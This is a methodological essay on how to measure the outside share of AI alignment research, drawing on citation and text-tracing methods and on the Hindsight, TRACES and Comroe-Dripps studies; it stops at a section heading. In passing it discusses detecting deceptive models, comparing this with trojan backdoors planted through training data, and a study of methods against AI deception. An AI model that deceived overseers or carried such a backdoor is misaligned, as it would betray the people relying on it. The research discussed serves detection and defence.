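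The best example comes from speech recognition. From 1989 to 1994, the American government ran contests and workshops that brought speech researchers to language-processing conferences. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen stopped publishing there once the contests ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by shifting their research towards language.

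Anderson and colleagues conclude that the contests were a bridge from older linguistic topics to the statistical methods that later dominated the field. Authors' movements fit this account, but they would look the same if the newcomers had come for the money and learned the methods on arrival. Sixteen out of 25 left, which suggests that money was important to many of them.

The archive covers only one field, so it shows where newcomers went next better than where they came from. A study of alignment would need a broader database, such as OpenAlex or dblp. The study could date each person's first safety paper and classify their papers from the five years before and after it. Many people would have no earlier papers because they entered safety research as students, and they should be grouped separately. The study would also have to record when each person joined the safety community, since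 someone can write a safety paper without ever joining.

People who move into the community make the outside share depend on when a study judges their membership. Here is an invented corpus of 1,000 alignment-relevant papers:

- 600 by people who never joined the safety community
- 250 by people who joined after writing them
- 60 by members who had come from another field
- 90 by members who had started out in safety research

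| What decides whether a paper is outside | Outside papers | Outside share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership when the author wrote the paper | 850 | 85% |
| Membership today | 600 | 60% |
| The field in which the author started | 910 | 91% |

Judging everyone by their current membership moves a quarter of the papers from outside to inside. It also means that later career moves change how past papers are classified. If a safety team hires a roboticist who has written 20 of the 600 papers, the outside share falls by two percentage points, although nobody has done any new research.

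Judging membership at the time of the work still gives the community full credit for the 60 papers by people who trained elsewhere. Some of what those people know came from outside, and no one can tell how much from their publication records. A study could at least report these papers separately, as contributions the community gained by hiring.

### From links to amounts

Co-authorship and career records can identify people who might have brought ideas into the safety community, but they are much weaker evidence of how much those people brought. A roboticist who co-authors ten papers with safety researchers by maintaining the equipment has ten times as many joint papers as one who introduces a method that everybody later uses in a single paper. Even a clear connection doesn't show which way the ideas moved, because the safety researcher may have taught the roboticist.

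If former roboticists use methods from robotics in their safety papers more often than other safety researchers working on the same problem do, they probably brought those methods with them. The comparison has to hold the problem fixed because former roboticists will tend to choose problems that suit their background.

Interviews with people who link the AI safety community to outside researchers would also help. Interviewers could select the 50 authors with the highest betweenness between the two groups from a co-author network with proper membership labels, and use a career study to add people who moved without ever writing a joint paper. They could ask each person which methods they brought, who used those methods first, and whether their new colleagues would soon have found the methods anyway. People may exaggerate their own importance, so the interviewers should ask those colleagues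 the same questions.

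## Tracing ideas through text where citations are missing

An idea can pass from one group to another without leaving a citation or a joint paper. A researcher may hear it in a talk and forget the source, or give it a new name. Sometimes two groups work out the same idea separately. When citations are missing, the wording of the papers may be the best evidence left of whether an idea was borrowed.

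If safety researchers borrowed an outside method without citing it, citation counts understate the outside share of influence. If they reinvented it, the outsiders came first but did not influence them. Reinvention also suggests that neither version made much counterfactual difference, since the idea would have turned up anyway.

### Renamed and rediscovered ideas in interpretability

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who works on interpretability, argued that his community kept reworking known problems under new names. His main example is neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The safety community calls this polysemanticity and explains it by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. But other machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on word meanings had used the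 terms "polysemous" and "superposition".

Casper also thought that detecting deceptive models was almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours an attacker plants through a model's training data. A survey of interpretability he co-wrote had 21 subsections, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four of them.

Some readers disagreed. One replied that groups often use different names for the same idea, and that their slightly different perspectives can be useful. To support the charge, Casper would have to point to a result that somebody presented as new but that was already in an older paper. Another reader thought the comparison with trojans went too far, because whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and deception need not make it behave very differently.

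A third exchange shows how hard these cases are to classify. A reader pointed out that causal scrubbing, a safety-community method for testing explanations of what a network does, resembled earlier academic work on causal abstraction. A member of the causal scrubbing team answered that they had known that work well but forgotten to cite it, and that they thought their own was importantly different. Citation data for the original post would show no link, and although comparing the texts might show a strong one, it couldn't show whether the earlier work had helped.

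*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how two communities came to study the insides of language models with little contact. Language-processing researchers were publishing such studies by 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models, where the approach was new. His group turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers followed, often because they worried about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some argued against publishing, fearing it would speed up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many language-processing researchers didn't know about this work. Popular guides for newcomers, meanwhile, started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

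One of these guides credited a 2022 paper with activation patching (copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes), but two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real advances, however. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which are components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier studies of single components. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, the quarrel also pushed both communities to re-examine and combine their methods.

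If the newcomers did not read the older papers, most of the overlap is rediscovery, and outside work may have had fairly little uncited influence on this part of safety research. Outsiders would still deserve credit for finding many of the results first.

The history also complicates keyword searches. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic", ranging from research on causal mechanisms inside a model to any research on interpretability. As the safety community's version attracted money and students, language-processing researchers adopted the label for work they were already doing. A count of papers using the term would show a surge of outside work even if outsiders had only changed their vocabulary. To avoid this, Saphra and Wiegreffe classified papers by how their lead authors had entered the field.

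### Following themes with topic models

Topic models need no list of keywords. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic is a set of probabilities for words, and each paper is a mixture of topics. One topic might give high probabilities to "arm", "grasp" and "trajectory", and a paper might be 70% that topic and 30% another. The software starts with random guesses and adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit the words in the papers. People then name each topic by reading its most probable words.

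David Hall, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning used this method in 2008 to follow ideas through language-processing papers from 1978 to 2006. They measured a topic's strength in a given year by averaging the share of each paper that it made up. They found that probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988 and that research on meaning declined sharply until about 2001. They also compared the mix of topics at three conferences and found that the conferences were becoming more similar.

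The same comparison could show whether interpretability papers from inside and outside the safety community are converging, but not which group is becoming more like the other. To find out, one could compare each group's papers with the other group's papers from the year before. If inside papers resemble the previous year's outside papers more than outside papers resemble the previous year's inside papers, ideas are more likely to be flowing into the safety community than out of it.

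Topic models are a poor way to decide which papers belong in a study, however. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) started with 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of language-processing papers. They cut these to 1,089 with keywords and then to 790 by removing irrelevant topic clusters. Three people then read the titles and abstracts and judged that only 497 were about alignment. Many of the keywords have several senses; "alignment", for example, can also mean matching the words of a translation to those of the original. The readers also noticed that terms such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" changed meaning from paper to paper.

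### Measuring influence from changes in wording

Sean Gerrish and David Blei designed their document influence model in 2010 for collections without citations. The model lets the vocabulary of each topic change over time and gives each paper an influence score. Roughly,

weight of a word next year = its weight this year + the sum over papers of (influence × use of the word) + random drift.

The software looks for the scores that best explain how the vocabulary changed. A paper that used "reward model" heavily just before the term spread gets a high score, whereas one that used it equally often five years later gets a very low one. In three large collections of scientific papers, the scores correlated significantly with citation counts. This is reassuring, but agreement with citations can't be the only test of a method meant to find what citations miss. An early user of a term may also have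 noticed a trend sooner than everyone else without influencing it.

Bryan Kelly and colleagues published a simpler measure in 2021 and applied it to American patents going back to 1840. They divided each patent's similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. A high ratio means the patent differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones.

To calculate similarity, the software counts the words in each text. If a and b are the counts of a given word in two texts, their cosine similarity is

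Σab / (√Σa² × √Σb²),

where the sums run over all words. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Kelly and colleagues also gave less weight to words that were already common when an inventor filed the patent.

Applied to alignment, the measure would compare each outside paper with earlier and later papers from the safety community. Here are three invented examples:

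| Outside paper | Average similarity to earlier safety papers | Average similarity to later safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method from robotics | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| Survey of known methods | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Paper on a fading topic | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The survey is closest to later safety papers, but it was almost as close to the earlier ones, so it probably had little influence. The robotics paper is more likely to have influenced the later work.

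The table uses averages because safety research is growing fast. Kelly and colleagues added up the similarities and then adjusted for the year of the patent. Without such an adjustment, a ratio of totals would mostly measure growth in the number of safety papers. The conference tracker found 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025. A paper from 2024 with an average similarity of 0.1 to both sets would have totals of 10.1 and 74.4, and a ratio of 7.4, even though safety papers had not become more similar to it.

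Renaming is a more serious problem. Suppose one short text uses "neuron" once and "entanglement" twice, while another uses "neuron" once and "superposition" twice, and the two terms refer to the same idea. The texts' cosine similarity is 1 / (√5 × √5), or 0.2. If they had used the same term, it would be 1. So a measure based on words can miss the cases that Casper complained about.

Embeddings help trace ideas because they can place texts with similar meanings close together even when the words differ. But they also place papers on the same subject close together when neither influenced the other. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026) points out that papers can share a task without one inheriting anything from the other, and that a paper can build on another's mechanism while describing it in very different words.

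### The first map of alignment writing

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, made the first attempt to map alignment writing by its content. They turned forum posts as well as papers into embeddings, sorted these into five clusters and listed the most prolific authors in each.

Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, all known for their work in robotics, had the most papers in the "agent alignment" cluster. This fits the idea that robotics has contributed a lot to reward learning. However, Abbeel and Dragan were also affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so a rule based on affiliation would place much of their later work inside the safety community. Paper counts also depend on how the collection was put together and how much people in each field usually publish.

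To find more alignment research on the preprint site arXiv, Kirchner and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite. Its area under the curve was 0.75, which means it would rate a random alignment paper as more alignment-like than a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is too inaccurate for a count, but the errors could help find alignment-relevant results from outside the safety community. Some of the cited papers that the classifier mistakes for alignment research may contain such results, so anyone looking for them could read those papers first.

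### How safety and ethics papers treat each other

Text can also show how seriously one field takes another. In their 2026 study of AI safety and AI ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, and one whose main subject is the relationship between the fields gets 4. "Integration" measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concepts and methods. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four groups:

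| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show that it is deliberate. A paper on making image classifiers more robust gets low scores on both scales even if its authors had no reason to discuss ethics.

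The number of engaged papers is also uncertain. The two researchers checked all 172 papers that the model first put in the three smaller groups, but only 100 of those it labeled disengaged. Even if all 100 labels were correct, the error rate among disengaged papers could be as high as 3%, which would mean about 100 missed papers.

A separate analysis of the papers' topics is more relevant to hidden influence. One of the researchers labelled each paper with up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy, drawn from lists for both fields. The ethics list supplied 28% of the labels on disengaged safety papers, and the safety list supplied 17% of the labels on disengaged ethics papers. Researchers in the two fields therefore work on some of the same problems without discussing each other's work. They may be borrowing ideas without saying so, or they may have arrived at the same problems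 separately.

### Labelling lineage with language models

Language models can now classify whether a paper's method derives from earlier work, based on how the paper describes that work. *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 1.03 million AI papers, using a model to sort citations into seven relations. Four of these (extends, improves, replaces and adapts) count as direct descent. The other three are using a component, making a comparison and giving background.

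For every relation except background, the model had to quote the passage that supported it. A program then discarded the link if the quotation wasn't in the paper, if the citing paper was older than the paper it was linked to, or if the two papers were already linked in the opposite direction. These checks catch invented quotations, but a real quotation may not support the relation the model assigned.

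Wu and colleagues compared the resulting network with the histories of methods in 30 surveys. They recovered 89.7% of the surveys' relations as paths through the network, and 92.0% of those paths had the right meaning, so they correctly recovered about 83% of the known relations. The test looked only for relations that experts had already described, so it doesn't measure how many of the network's 9.4 million links are wrong. The links also start from citations, so the method can classify cited influences but can't find uncited ones.

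People find these judgements difficult too. For *MasterSet* (2026), six AI researchers labelled how earlier papers related to later ones. Their agreement on two tasks was 0.46 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The language model disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with one another. This level of agreement may be enough to compare large groups of papers, but not to settle whether a particular safety paper derives from a particular robotics paper.

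A good test should also hide the model's answer from the readers. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), three students checked 300 links while seeing the relation the software had assigned, which could have made them more inclined to accept it. Reading the model's reasons raised Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's agreement with it from 0.48 to 0.68 for engagement and from 0.38 to 0.62 for integration. To estimate the outside share, readers should also check inside and outside sources separately, in case the model makes more mistakes with one than the other.

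Asking researchers about their own work avoids some of this guesswork. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) asked 184 lead authors which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, the projects behind their 207 computer science papers. Of the papers they picked, 49.5% came from outside the project's subject area.

Similarity to the research question was a bad guide to which papers the authors would credit, since the related papers they rejected were at least as similar as those they credited. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the finished paper and its bibliography, identified only 32.2% of the papers credited with helping on a project's central question. Treating a model's list of a paper's predecessors as complete is therefore risky. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-5 choose five to ten key predecessors for each of 3,819 papers, and each list could omit many works that the paper's authors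 would name.

*IdeaAnchor* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that the five to seven earlier works its model picks for each paper closely match those that authors credit. Both results could be right, because a short list can consist mostly of genuine influences and still omit many others. Omissions are especially likely here because Kim and colleagues also counted papers that could have helped.

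That wording also affects their most striking figure. For questions about a particular subfield, the finished papers didn't cite 43.6% of the works that their authors picked. Some of these were works the authors hadn't come across at the time, so they are missed opportunities and shouldn't be counted as hidden influence. For central questions, only 4.5% of the picks were uncited, though that may be too low because the draft lists for those questions came from papers already in the bibliography.

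Studies also disagree about what counts as lineage. *LINEAGE* (2026) traces it through the earlier methods used as baselines in a paper's experiments. But these comparisons don't necessarily show where a method's ideas came from, since a safety team may test its method against a well-known outside one without borrowing anything from it.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Two papers can be alike because one influenced the other, because both drew on a common source, or by chance. Dates rule out some possibilities. A paper can't have influenced work that was finished before the paper became available, so the dates should be those of the first public version. This matters a lot for the safety community, where an idea may appear on a forum a year or more before it reaches a conference.

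Dates can also give a rough estimate of outside influence across a whole set of papers. In an invented example, researchers find 200 pairs of closely matching papers, one from inside the safety community and one from outside. The papers in each pair came out within two years of each other, and neither cites the other. The outside paper was first in 140 pairs and the inside paper in 60. If coincidences and common sources are equally likely to put either paper first, they can explain at most 120 pairs, 60 in each order. Outsiders would then have influenced at least 80 of the inside papers.

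The equal split is a strong assumption, because if outsiders usually publish faster, their papers would come first more often without influencing anyone. One could test this with matching pairs whose authors say they had never seen each other's work.

Shared references help identify common sources. If a safety paper and a robotics paper cite the same 1990s method, each may have taken the idea from it. But a shared reference is weaker evidence in recent papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) notes that language models may now generate citations with an unknown amount of human oversight, and that earlier studies found these models favour high-impact papers even more than people do. Two recent papers may therefore share a famous reference because a language model suggested it to both teams.

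The authors can say whether they had read the earlier paper, heard about it from a colleague or come up with the idea themselves. As with interviews about career moves, asking several team members separately is worthwhile. In a small test on one paper, Kim and colleagues found that the co-authors picked only 43% to 60% of the works the first author had named. Interviewers who speak to only one author could therefore miss much of what influenced a project.

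Tracing ideas through text doesn't work for unpublished research. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) diagrammed the innovations behind AI systems up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but could not do the same for newer systems because companies had begun to withhold even basic details. If a company uses a robotics method to align its chatbot without disclosing it, there may be no text to compare, and only its employees could say where the method came from.

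## What defence and medical research learned from tracing backwards

An investigator can also start from a technology in use and ask the people who built it where each idea came from. American government evaluators first did this on a large scale in the 1960s, to learn how much useful technology came from research that wasn't aimed at producing it. The estimates ranged from almost none in one study to about 70% in another.

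### Weapons and video recorders

The US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight in 1965 to find out what it was getting for its research money. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. They compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job, listed what was new, and traced the new parts back to "events". *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, defines an event as a new idea together with the scientific or engineering work that tested it. The teams had about three months for each system. They looked only at work done after the Second World War and documented 710 events.

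The project's researchers classified basic research as "directed" if its purpose was to solve an assigned problem and "undirected" if it was to extend scientific knowledge. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported that only 0.3% of events, about two of the 710, came from undirected science. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95%.

Hindsight also gives an approximate outside share under a funder rule. The Defense Department directly funded more than 85% of the events, and defence companies funded another 9%, partly with income from earlier defence contracts. The outside share was therefore about 15% if only the department's direct funding counts as inside, and about 5% if the companies' money counts too. Between 1945 and 1963, the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion, so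 the other funders would have accounted for almost 40% of the events if every dollar had been equally useful to weapons designers.

Both figures are well below 40%, so research the department paid for was more likely to end up in its weapons. But engineers may have known the department's own research best, and some might have found a substitute elsewhere if it hadn't existed.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a reply called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology finished it in 1968. They traced the origins of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas) and the magnetic ferrites used in early computer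 memory. Some of the events they identified dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and included work in telephone engineering, ceramics and the theory of magnetism before a computer maker used them in the early 1950s.

TRACES sorted events into three classes. "Non-mission" research sought knowledge without special regard for its use, "mission-oriented" research served a specific application, and the third class was product development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research.

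### Why the answers were so far apart

The usual explanation is that Hindsight didn't look back far enough. Sherwin and Isenson said their results didn't call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. Even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a study with a 20-year window would miss most of it.

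However, the dates of the TRACES events show that the window explains only part of the gap. About 30% of the non-mission events and 62% of the mission-oriented ones happened in the 20 years before the innovation. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. A 20-year window would keep 21 of those 70. It would also keep at least 19 of the other 30, assuming that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is still more than a hundred times Hindsight's 0.3%.

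The choice of cases probably matters more. Hindsight studied upgrades, so it could not count anything the older system already contained. The Minuteman II missile improved on the Minuteman I, so Hindsight left out the physics behind both. TRACES studied novel products and ended each history when the product appeared, whereas Hindsight kept counting events while engineers developed the weapon. About 60% of the Minuteman II events happened after development had begun, when nearly everyone involved would have been working on a known problem.

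Hindsight found fewer events as it looked further back, and the decline began well before its 20-year limit. This could mean that a longer search would have found little, which would support the short window. But we would expect the same decline if people had forgotten where older ideas came from, or if the older ideas were already in the previous weapon.

The definitions also differed. A Hindsight event had to include a test of an idea that led towards a particular component, a requirement that suits engineering better than theory. The Hindsight report says that undirected science, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, reached engineers mostly through education and handbooks. It adds that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Almost none of this knowledge appears among the 710 events, and the report warns readers not to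 judge the value of science as a whole from these events.

In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation, working independently and without detailed rules. A team could call the first demonstration of a new concept non-mission research, while Hindsight's coders might have called it technology. Both studies also gave every event equal weight. A critic at the NSF complained that Hindsight counted the transistor as a single event, although it changed what nearly every later weapon could do.

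Both sponsors had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department wanted to develop weapons efficiently, and the NSF needed a case for undirected research. A 1966 draft of Hindsight said that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons. Officials at the NSF and the White House science office expressed concern, and the published version instead said that recent science had contributed most when it was "oriented". This doesn't show that anyone altered the data, but it's a reason to ask for the data as well as the summary.

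### Tracing medical advances

Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, worried that politicians would apply Hindsight's lessons to medicine. They objected in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) that the scientists who had replied to Hindsight had all picked their own examples. Comroe and Dripps instead asked physicians and surgeons to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, and open-heart surgery headed almost every list.

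For each of the top ten advances, Comroe and Dripps worked backwards by asking what people had to learn before each step was possible. Open-heart surgery needed a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs. The machine needed safe transfusions, new plastics and a drug to stop blood from clotting. Surgeons also needed the electrocardiogram to monitor the heart, which led back to Benjamin Franklin's discovery in 1752 that lightning is electricity. It is hard to say where such a search should end. Antibiotics, for example, required the discovery of bacteria, which required the microscope.

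Comroe and Dripps published their results in 1976. They had examined about 4,000 articles and, with consultants' help, selected 529 as essential to one or more of the ten advances. They reported that 41% of these key articles were not clinically oriented and 62% described basic research.

The 62% figure became famous, but the 41% is closer to the share of key articles that came from people who weren't aiming at medical uses. Comroe and Dripps called an article clinically oriented if it mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease, not counting speculation at the end. They called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the motive. By that definition, a cardiologist who studied why a drug lowers blood pressure would be doing basic research. Since 62% of the key articles were basic and only 41% were not clinically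 oriented, at least 21% must have been both basic and clinically oriented.

Even the 41% depends on what scientists chose to write. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010) quotes two biologists who admit that they and many colleagues have contrived links to human disease to help a grant or paper. If scientists did this in the articles that Comroe and Dripps read, the true share of articles by people with no medical aim was higher than 41%.

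Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). He pointed out that nobody could tell how Comroe and Dripps had chosen their doctors, how many had replied or how they had counted the votes. Greek and Greek, who oppose much animal research, report that he also noticed that the top ten left out the discovery that smoking damages the heart and lungs. Smith thought most doctors treating these diseases considered it the most important advance. That discovery came from studying patients, so leaving it out may have raised the share of basic research.

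### The attempt to repeat the study

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. To improve on the vote, they ran two pilot rounds and then sent a questionnaire to 1,758 people working in the field, 45% of whom replied. Ventilators came first, followed by replacement surfactant (a substance that keeps the lungs from collapsing) and steroids given to the mother before a premature birth. The steroids may have ranked too high, because an office error had put them on the form twice. Grant and colleagues studied these three advances and, after talking to their sponsors, added intravenous feeding and ultrasound, which had come sixth and tenth, so their final list was not purely the doctors' choice either.

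They then struggled to define essential knowledge. Under a strict definition, every advance had much the same history, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to the clinic, but a looser definition could include statistics, engineering and almost anything else. Doctors had known about the steroids for years, for example, but adopted them widely only after researchers combined the results of several trials, so the statistical method for combining trials was arguably as essential as the biology.

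Grant and colleagues also found no repeatable method for choosing the key papers. Comroe and Dripps had drawn up tables of articles for 137 bodies of knowledge and sent 42 of these to outside reviewers, but they didn't say how they had picked the 42. For each table, the reviewers selected 8.4 key articles on average, while Comroe and Dripps selected 6.7. There was no measure of how often the two groups selected the same articles. The total also changed, from 529 key articles in the 1976 paper to 663 in a longer report a year later. Grant and colleagues concluded that the study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

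They switched to tracing citations. They collected papers from 1995 to 1999 on each of the five advances, ranked the works cited in those papers by how often they were cited there, and kept the top 5%. They repeated this with the references of the papers they had kept until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance, and the lag was about 17 years.

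| Study | Cases | How far back | Share of undirected or basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | 1945 | 0.3% undirected |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | 1850s | about 70% non-mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 41% not clinically oriented, 62% basic |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | 2–21% basic |

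The low result doesn't refute the 62%, because the field, the depth of the search and the method of finding papers were all different. Keeping only the most cited 5% also favours papers that many clinicians cite, so a chemist whose discovery reached medicine through one famous clinical paper could go uncounted. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into the figures.

The failed replication does show that the 62% figure was weak evidence, though it had great influence. When *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) appeared in Times Higher Education, funders were still citing the study to defend laboratory research. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) later defended the study in an argument about animal experiments.

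Even with better coding, backward tracing can't show how often a kind of research succeeds, because it starts from successes. Greek and Greek cite a study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues that worked forwards from 101 promising basic papers published between 1979 and 1983. Of these, 27 led to randomised trials and five to a licensed treatment. A funder needs to know the success rate too, because basic research could be behind most advances and still rarely lead to one, if there is enough of it.

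### Random funding and unexpected results

Tracing also can't show what would have happened without the research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, came closer to estimating this by using the way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds those assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are nearly equal in quality, so which of them get funded is close to random.

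Azoulay and colleagues divided medical research into areas by disease, scientific topic and year. Suppose an area has ten grant applications close to the funding cut-off, and on average five should succeed. If seven do, the area gets a windfall of two grants that has little to do with how promising it was. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of the extra money by comparing areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

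They found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. To allow for public money displacing private research, they also counted patents on related subjects that didn't cite any NIH-funded work. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so earlier studies that looked for benefits only within the same disease had missed about half of the effect.

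This is the best evidence here on counterfactual contribution, but it only counts patents. A few patents are worth far more than the rest, so the share of value that went to other diseases could be much higher or lower than half.

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, asked a simpler question on a larger scale: how often do publications cover topics that their grants didn't? The NIH labels its grants with categories such as a disease or a type of research. Aslan and colleagues trained software on these labels and used it to label the resulting publications. They had about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a publication, covering some 716,000 publications. In 70% of the pairs, the publication had at least one category that the grant lacked. Merging similar categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", lowered the figure to 58%.

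A count of papers with at least one unexpected category is very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a paper has five labels and the software gets each wrong 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one category will wrongly appear unexpected. The average share of unexpected categories is less sensitive. It was 40% before merging and 33% after.

Aslan and colleagues also had two experts label a small sample by hand. The experts found an unexpected disease in 22 of 38 pairs, compared with 19 for the software, so software errors probably don't explain most of the result. But an unexpected category shows only that a paper touched on another subject, not that anyone working on that subject found the paper useful.

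These results are compatible with Hindsight because they concern a different kind of distance. A cancer grant that helps with diabetes is still medical research with a medical purpose. Hindsight also found plenty of this spillover, with more than 80% of its events used in more than one weapon system. Results often help with a neighbouring problem, even if undirected science rarely leads straight to a weapon.

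### Rules for a new study

A new study could avoid most of the older studies' mistakes. Whoever runs it should choose the cases by a published rule before looking into their history, for example by asking practitioners to vote and taking the top ten, whatever they are. The sponsor shouldn't be able to add any. The cases should include both new techniques and improvements to old ones, with separate results for each, because Hindsight and TRACES suggest the two have different kinds of history.

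Researchers also have to fix the time window in advance. Recording the date of every event takes little work, and it lets them report the share for the last 10, 20 and 50 years, so readers can see how much the result depends on the window. Knowledge that every student learns, such as calculus, should go on a separate list. Otherwise some coders will include so much of it that it dominates the count, and others will leave it out.

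A coding manual should define an event and specify how necessary it must have been to count. It should also work through difficult cases, such as whether a paper is essential if three other groups were about to publish the same thing, or whether a single sentence about a possible use makes research mission-oriented. Comroe and Dripps wrote down a clear answer to the second question, so readers can disagree with it.

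At least two people should code each event independently, without knowing what result the study's organisers expect. Aslan and colleagues shuffled their abstracts so that the experts couldn't see which grant had paid for which paper. In a study of alignment, one pair of coders could judge whether a result was essential, and a second pair, working separately, could check whether its authors belonged to the safety community.

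Small shares need especially careful coding. If Hindsight's coders had moved ten borderline events into undirected science, that category's share would have risen from 0.3% to 1.7%. A new study should publish every event with its date, its codes and the passage or interview behind them, so that critics can recount under their own rules. It should also report how much research each group was doing at the time, as Hindsight did with spending. An outside share of 60% would be proportionate if outsiders did 60% of the research, but low if they did 95%.

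Tracing backwards is slow. Hindsight took about 40 person-years, or two for each system. Searchable archives and language models should make it faster, but much of the evidence will still have to come from interviews. The Hindsight report says ideas moved from science to technology largely through personal contact, which leaves few records.

### Where alignment is different

Most of these studies classify research by whether it was undirected or basic, while the outside share depends on who did it. A roboticist paid to make a robot arm follow instructions is doing directed research outside the safety community, and a safety researcher who studies idealised agents out of curiosity is doing undirected research inside it. Much outside work on alignment is more like research on a neighbouring disease than like Franklin's work on lightning, so the NIH studies are probably a better guide to the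 outside share than Hindsight's 0.3%, though they can't give a figure for it.

Success is also harder to recognise in alignment than in medicine or defence. Doctors can see whether patients survive open-heart surgery, and a navy can test a torpedo. Companies can check whether a training method makes today's chatbots follow instructions, but they can't check whether it will work on systems much more capable than their testers. Tracing back from methods in use therefore favours work on problems that have already come up, as does counting only adopted results.

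Tracing backwards can also undercount recent research, because research often takes years to be used. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. AI moves faster than weapons development did, but the safety community has run many experiments on neural networks only since about 2017. Some of its work may not have had time to prove useful, while outside fields have had decades. A study that traced today's techniques backwards could therefore credit outsiders with a larger share than the same study would in 2040.

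## Where the alignment techniques now in use came from

Developers train a chatbot in several stages to make it behave as people want. The origins of most of these stages can be traced, because nearly every step in their development has a dated paper that lists its authors' employers and describes what they were trying to do.

Two recent sources show which techniques are in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes how developers trained models such as DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports on 1,601 training methods that AI agents devised against problems such as deception, and counts the techniques the agents chose.

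Here, a step counts as coming from inside the safety community if any of its authors belonged to it at the time by identity, employer or funding. At AI companies, only people on safety teams count as members.

### Preference training

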